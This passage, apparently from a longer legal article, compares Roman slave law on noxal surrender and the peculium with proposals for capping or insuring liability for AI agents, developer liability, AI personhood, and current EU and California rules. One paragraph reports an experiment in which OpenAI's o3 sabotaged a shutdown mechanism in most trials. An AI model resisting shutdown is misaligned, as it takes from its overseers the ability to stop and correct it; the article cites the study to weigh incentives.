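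These suggestions don't use noxal surrender, which could cap the owner's liability at a very different amount. If Stichus was worth 2,000 and managed a fund of 10,000, a large claim for theft would cost his owner only 2,000. Under a cap like Pagallo's, the owner of a robot in the same position could lose 10,000 on top of whatever the insurance paid. Extending the peculium to torts is a modern idea, and it may be better for victims than the Roman rule.

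Pagallo also cautions that the usefulness of Roman commercial law does not mean people should treat robots as slaves. Pagallo thinks robots deserve some respect as "informational objects", and that owners might one day be prosecuted for destroying them without good reason. Few lawyers would go that far, but those who do would find it hard to accept Mulligan's suggestion that a victim could take a baseball bat to the robot.

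### One remedy among several

Heine and Quintavalla find the digital peculium fascinating but think its supporters have borrowed only one part of a larger system. The Romans had several remedies, and which one applied depended on what the master had authorised and whether he had gained.

This criticism is stronger than it may first appear. A company that uses an AI agent to sell goods on its website is much like a master who put a slave in charge of a shop. A Roman customer would have recovered the whole debt through the *actio institoria*. The *actio de peculio* was most useful when the master had not authorised the deal. Since businesses generally give their agents a definite job, a lawmaker who followed Rome closely would often leave businesses with unlimited liability for contracts within that job. Katz's register is more generous to owners, because it would cap their liability even for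 deals they wanted the agent to make.

Heine and Quintavalla suggest modern uses for the neglected actions. If an AI were treated like the shop manager, its owner would be liable for the tasks it was supposed to perform in the business, and the producer or programmer might be liable for the rest. This rule would be easy to apply to an agent that sells train tickets, but much harder to apply to one whose only instruction is to look after the company's purchasing.

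They would use the *actio de in rem verso* where a person and an AI work so closely together that no one can tell which made the mistake. An owner who profited from the work would compensate the customer and could then try to recover the money from the producer. However, the Roman action allowed recovery only up to the master's gain, which might be much smaller than the customer's loss. They also see a use for the *actio tributoria* when pricing systems learn to collude. A court would identify the owners by their profits and divide a common pool among the victims. This resemblance is weaker, because the Roman action divided one slave's trading stock among people with claims on it and did not help identify who was responsible.

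More broadly, they recommend a menu of rules for different kinds of AI, from which the parties could usually choose. Lawmakers could learn from experience which rules worked. But a Roman master who had ordered a deal himself could not choose the *actio de peculio*, because his own conduct determined which actions the creditor could bring. If modern owners could choose freely, most would presumably pick the liability cap, and creditors would need the power to refuse or to charge more.

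Roman history is no clear guide to which rule should come first. Most specialists believe that the praetors introduced unlimited liability before the capped actions. The historian Luuk de Ligt argues that limited liability came earlier, and that the praetors turned to full liability once they paid more attention to creditors. Heine and Quintavalla accept that the evidence cannot settle the matter, but they think the dispute shows that a lawmaker has to decide whose interests to start from. A cap lets owners experiment without risking bankruptcy. Full liability protects the people they deal with, and lawmakers can add caps later if innovation suffers. Heine and Quintavalla consider it reasonable to begin with limited liability for AI and save more elaborate rules for when the technology is more capable and better established.

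They do not offer Roman law as a blueprint or as an argument for making robots legal persons. Slaves were human beings who could think and feel, and they did a far wider range of work than the AI systems of 2023 could do on their own. The praetors could also take account of how a rule would affect a slave's behaviour. A slave who hoped to buy his freedom had a reason to look after his fund. An AI agent has no such stake in the money set aside for its debts, so any financial pressure to take care has to fall on its owner or developer.

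## Objections to the liability cap and to the slavery comparison

Critics can object to both noxal surrender and the peculium because they limited what an owner could lose and because they belonged to the law of slavery.

### Why a capped owner takes too little care

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm in a year, and its owner could halve this chance by spending $3,000 on tests. The tests would reduce the expected harm (the chance multiplied by the amount) from $10,000 to $5,000, so an owner who had to pay for all the harm would spend $3,000 to save $5,000. If the law caps the owner's loss at $100,000, the tests reduce the owner's expected loss only from $1,000 to $500. That saving is less than the price of the tests, so the owner skips them and other people bear most of the extra risk.

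More generally, if a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a harm H by d, an owner with a cap of K gains from it only when

c < d × min(K, H).

In the example, the cap would have to exceed $600,000 before the owner had a financial reason to pay for the tests. Noxal liability sets the cap at the offender's value, so the owner of a $20,000 delivery robot would save only $100 by spending the $3,000. For software that the owner can copy freely, the saving would be almost nothing.

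Roman law reduced this problem by denying the option of surrender to an owner who knew of the wrong and could have stopped it. A modern court could similarly hold owners fully liable for their own negligence. If it learned that an owner had refused to spend $3,000 to prevent $5,000 of expected harm, it might award the victim the whole $1,000,000. The cap would then be most harmful where a court cannot check what the owner did, such as how carefully someone reviewed the agent's work.

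### Many small funds and one shared defect

Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, argues in *Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) that AI makes the problem worse. Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets, and examines when such a grant is compatible with efficient care, which broadly means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The analysis assumes that owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, and that many of these entities run on the same underlying model.

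Because entities cost little to create, an owner can split one activity among many thinly funded ones. A business that kept ten agents and $1,000,000 in one company could pay in full for a $1,000,000 accident. If it put each agent in its own company with $100,000, the total capital would be the same, but the victim could recover only $100,000. A rule requiring $100,000 per company would not prevent this. Zucca finds that an owner keeps most of the protection even when each entity holds a few units. With two agents in each company, the victim would recover $200,000 and lose $800,000.

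*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar entity, the A-corp, a company that humans would own and whose money and contracts AI agents would control. The article predicts that the costs of registration and capital would discourage anyone from creating one for every agent, and points out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Courts could also make the owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") if an A-corp had too little capital. The comparison with AT&T is weak because software, unlike a telephone company's staff and networks, is cheap to divide. Veil piercing is more useful, but victims have to argue for it in each case. Zucca would add together the liability of all entities under common control, so a victim would not have to prove that the owner had abused the corporate form.

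Agents that share a model are harder to insure because one defect can affect all of them at once, and pooling the agents doesn't spread that risk. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance each year of a $1,000,000 accident. It can expect about ten accidents a year, and in most years between four and sixteen, so premiums a little above $10,000 each, with a modest reserve, would cover the claims. If all the accidents instead come from one defect, which has a 1% chance each year of affecting every agent, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year when the defect appears.

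The developer's incentives then matter most, but Zucca argues that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm that their defects cause. Zucca compares this to a securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer resembles the lender, but the victims who end up with the risk cannot price it. Securitization rules require someone to retain at least 5% of the risk. Zucca concludes that, for efficient care, a developer would have to retain nearly all of the loss that the businesses deploying its model cannot pay. If no one can observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm.

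In the earlier example, the owner's $100,000 leaves $900,000 unpaid. A developer responsible for 5% of that would save only $225 in expected losses by halving the chance of an accident. If the precaution cost $3,000, the developer would have to bear two-thirds of the unpaid loss for it to pay for itself. At $4,400, the precaution would still be worthwhile for society, but the developer would have to bear about 98%.

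Zucca also criticizes capital rules based only on solvency, such as the 99.5% insurance standard, which requires a firm to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure with a 0.4% chance of happening each year falls outside that standard, so a developer who halved the chance would still have to hold the same amount of capital. Zucca would make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models, require them to hold capital to pay for it, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. This remedy works best for harm that developers can prevent, so a business that gives its agent reckless instructions needs a separate incentive.

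### Encouragement, certainty and insurance

The main argument for a cap is that it encourages people to use a beneficial technology. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, expect machine error to cost society far less than human negligence, and think that a move to robots would reduce the cost of accidents even if the law could do nothing else. If a human doing the agent's job would cause $30,000 of expected harm a year, even the untested agent, at $10,000, is an improvement. But full liability would also favour the agent, because an employer liable for the human's accidents would expect to pay $30,000. A cap therefore helps only if something else deters owners. For example, a small business might refuse to risk a judgment that would bankrupt it, and might find no insurer willing to cover the whole amount.

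A published fund, as on Katz's register, also gives suppliers certainty, since they can ask for payment in advance if the balance is small. A pedestrian cannot do this before an accident, so the argument is much stronger for contracts than for torts. *How to Count AIs* adds that limited liability would persuade owners to put their agents into registered companies, which would help victims find out whom to sue. The proposal allows for increasing owners' liability, or even removing the cap, if experience shows that they should pay more.

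A minimum fund can restore some of the incentive to take care. In the example it would have to be above $600,000, which is a lot to set aside against a 1% risk. Compulsory insurance would tie up less money. A premium that just covered the expected claims would be $10,000 a year, or $5,000 for an agent whose owner had paid for the tests, and the discount would make the tests worth buying. But if the insurer cannot tell who has done the tests, it has to charge everyone the same, and a fully insured owner saves nothing by being careful. The insurance would still help to pay victims.

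In *Back to (for) the Future*, Deibel (2021) favours compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund and sees it as directly analogous to noxal liability. Deibel expects the limit on cover to depend on the AI's market value or on the financial benefit it brings. A limit based on market value would bring back the Roman mismatch between the cap and the harm.

### Borrowing from the law of slavery

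The moral objection is that a society that condemns slavery should not model its laws on slave law. Roman masters beat, tortured and sexually exploited their slaves, and the rules on slaves' debts helped masters profit from slavery. Describing those rules as clever commercial law can make slavery sound more reasonable than it was. Chesterman (2026) also warns in *From Slaves to Synths* that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivializing the moral achievement of human rights.

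Deibel replies that the comparison does not defend slavery, which was immoral in Rome and is immoral now. It examines how Roman jurists allocated responsibility for the acts of those under someone else's control, and a lawyer can learn from their reasoning without reviving their institutions. Deibel cites the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that liability without fault for other people's acts is not a general principle of law and that lawmakers introduce it for special reasons. On this view, lawmakers need present-day reasons for a cap or fund, wherever the idea came from.

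Limiting the comparison to the allocation of risk answers the charge that borrowing a rule endorses slavery, but it also makes the Roman source less important. Someone who can defend the rule without mentioning slaves can leave them out. But Deibel goes beyond the allocation of risk. The article suggests that an AI with some legal capacity might one day resemble a freed slave, who still owed services to the former master. The moral objection applies with more force to this comparison of status.

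The factual objection is that slaves were human beings, and Roman law relied on this even while it classed them as things. Deibel gives the example of a usufruct, a right to use someone else's property and keep what it produces. A person with a usufruct over a slave woman did not acquire her children, because she was not only a thing. Slaves also responded to the hope of freedom, which was realistic. Deibel reports that owners in the early empire freed about one slave in ten every five years. The prospect of being surrendered to an angry victim presumably deterred some slaves from theft.

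Guerra and colleagues point out that robots have no freedom or wealth to lose, so the threat of liability does not deter them. *How to Count AIs* argues that liability can deter agents that pursue goals. An agent that runs a warehouse, for example, needs money for stock and for its own computing power. It should therefore avoid losing a fund that pays for both, whether or not it is conscious.

There is limited evidence that AI agents would respond so sensibly to incentives. *How to Count AIs* describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the prompt mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Some models do act to keep running, but this incentive varies with the wording of the prompt, which makes it less dependable than a slave's wish to be free.

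The penalty also has to fall on the right agent. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where people blame Anna whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. Likewise, emptying the fund of one copy of an AI agent will restrain another copy only if the two share goals. Even an agent that guards its fund carefully can lose no more than the fund, so a cap weakens its incentive to avoid harm, just as it weakens the owner's.

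### Companies and electronic persons

Chesterman objects on more practical grounds that legislatures can already create entities with limited liability, so they do not need Roman law to do it for AI. He calls relying on the discarded law of slavery "not the strongest case to be made". Pagallo himself has called the peculium a sort of "proto-limited liability company". A business can already put an agent's money into a subsidiary, which is subject to established rules on fraud and veil piercing.

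This argument is persuasive on the cap. The Roman rules still offer a distinction that company law mostly lacks, since a master's liability depended on whether he had authorised the deal. Shareholders normally keep their protection even when they wanted the company to make the deal. A legislature could adopt the Roman distinction without comparing AI agents to slaves.

The law could instead make the AI itself a legal person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate, so an AI could have some duties without having every right. Guerra and colleagues describe a more specific scheme by the legal scholars Bertolini and Episcopo, in which an electronic person would have to register, publish information about itself, hold minimum capital and perhaps carry insurance. Victims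 would then have one obvious defendant.

Chesterman thinks that legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim against the car, which would be pointless if the car owned nothing. A minimum capital requirement would give victims something to claim, but they would still bear any loss above that amount. Companies are also legal persons, but they are groups of humans, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes a similar worry, which critics call "responsibility laundering", and notes that Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person. Chesterman would rather strengthen existing law by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security for possible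 harm.

### If AI systems had interests of their own

A separate moral worry concerns the AI itself. Chesterman finds no evidence that any existing system is conscious, but accepts that if machines developed consciousness and emotion, refusing to recognise them might echo past exclusions. The comparison with slavery would then become literal, because noxal surrender would hand a being that could suffer to someone with a grudge against it, and a digital peculium would hold money that the being managed but could not own.

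In arguing for revenge, Mulligan compares robots only to blameworthy humans and to rocks. This does not allow for beings like dogs and small children, which can suffer but are not blameworthy. Justinian condemned the surrender of children as inhuman, and surrendering a conscious AI would invite the same criticism. The fund would be easier to reform than surrender, because a legislature could let the AI own it. Compulsory insurance would need even less change, since it compensates the victim without giving anyone power over the AI.

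### Current law in Europe and California

The European Parliament came closest to the Roman model in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The same resolution suggested limited liability for owners, users and manufacturers who contributed to a compensation fund, which would have worked rather like a peculium for torts. Neither idea became law, and the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products (Pizzetti 2025, *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*). Owners therefore cannot use the resolution to limit their liability.

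EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into effect. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. A supplier whose customer's agent failed to pay would have no claim under it. The directive does not let a company limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and handing over the agent or a fund would not end the claim. It mainly covers manufacturers and sellers, so national law largely determines the liability of an owner who only uses an agent.

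The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so it neither caps owners' liability nor helps victims. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Like Zucca's remedy, it would put responsibility on developers.

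California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is almost the reverse of the Roman rule. A Roman owner could limit the loss because the slave had acted without the owner's knowledge. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability. The statute gives owners no right to surrender the agent or a fund instead of paying. But it does not change company law, so an owner can still run an agent through a thinly funded company and lose only what the company holds, unless a court pierces the veil or finds the owner personally at fault.
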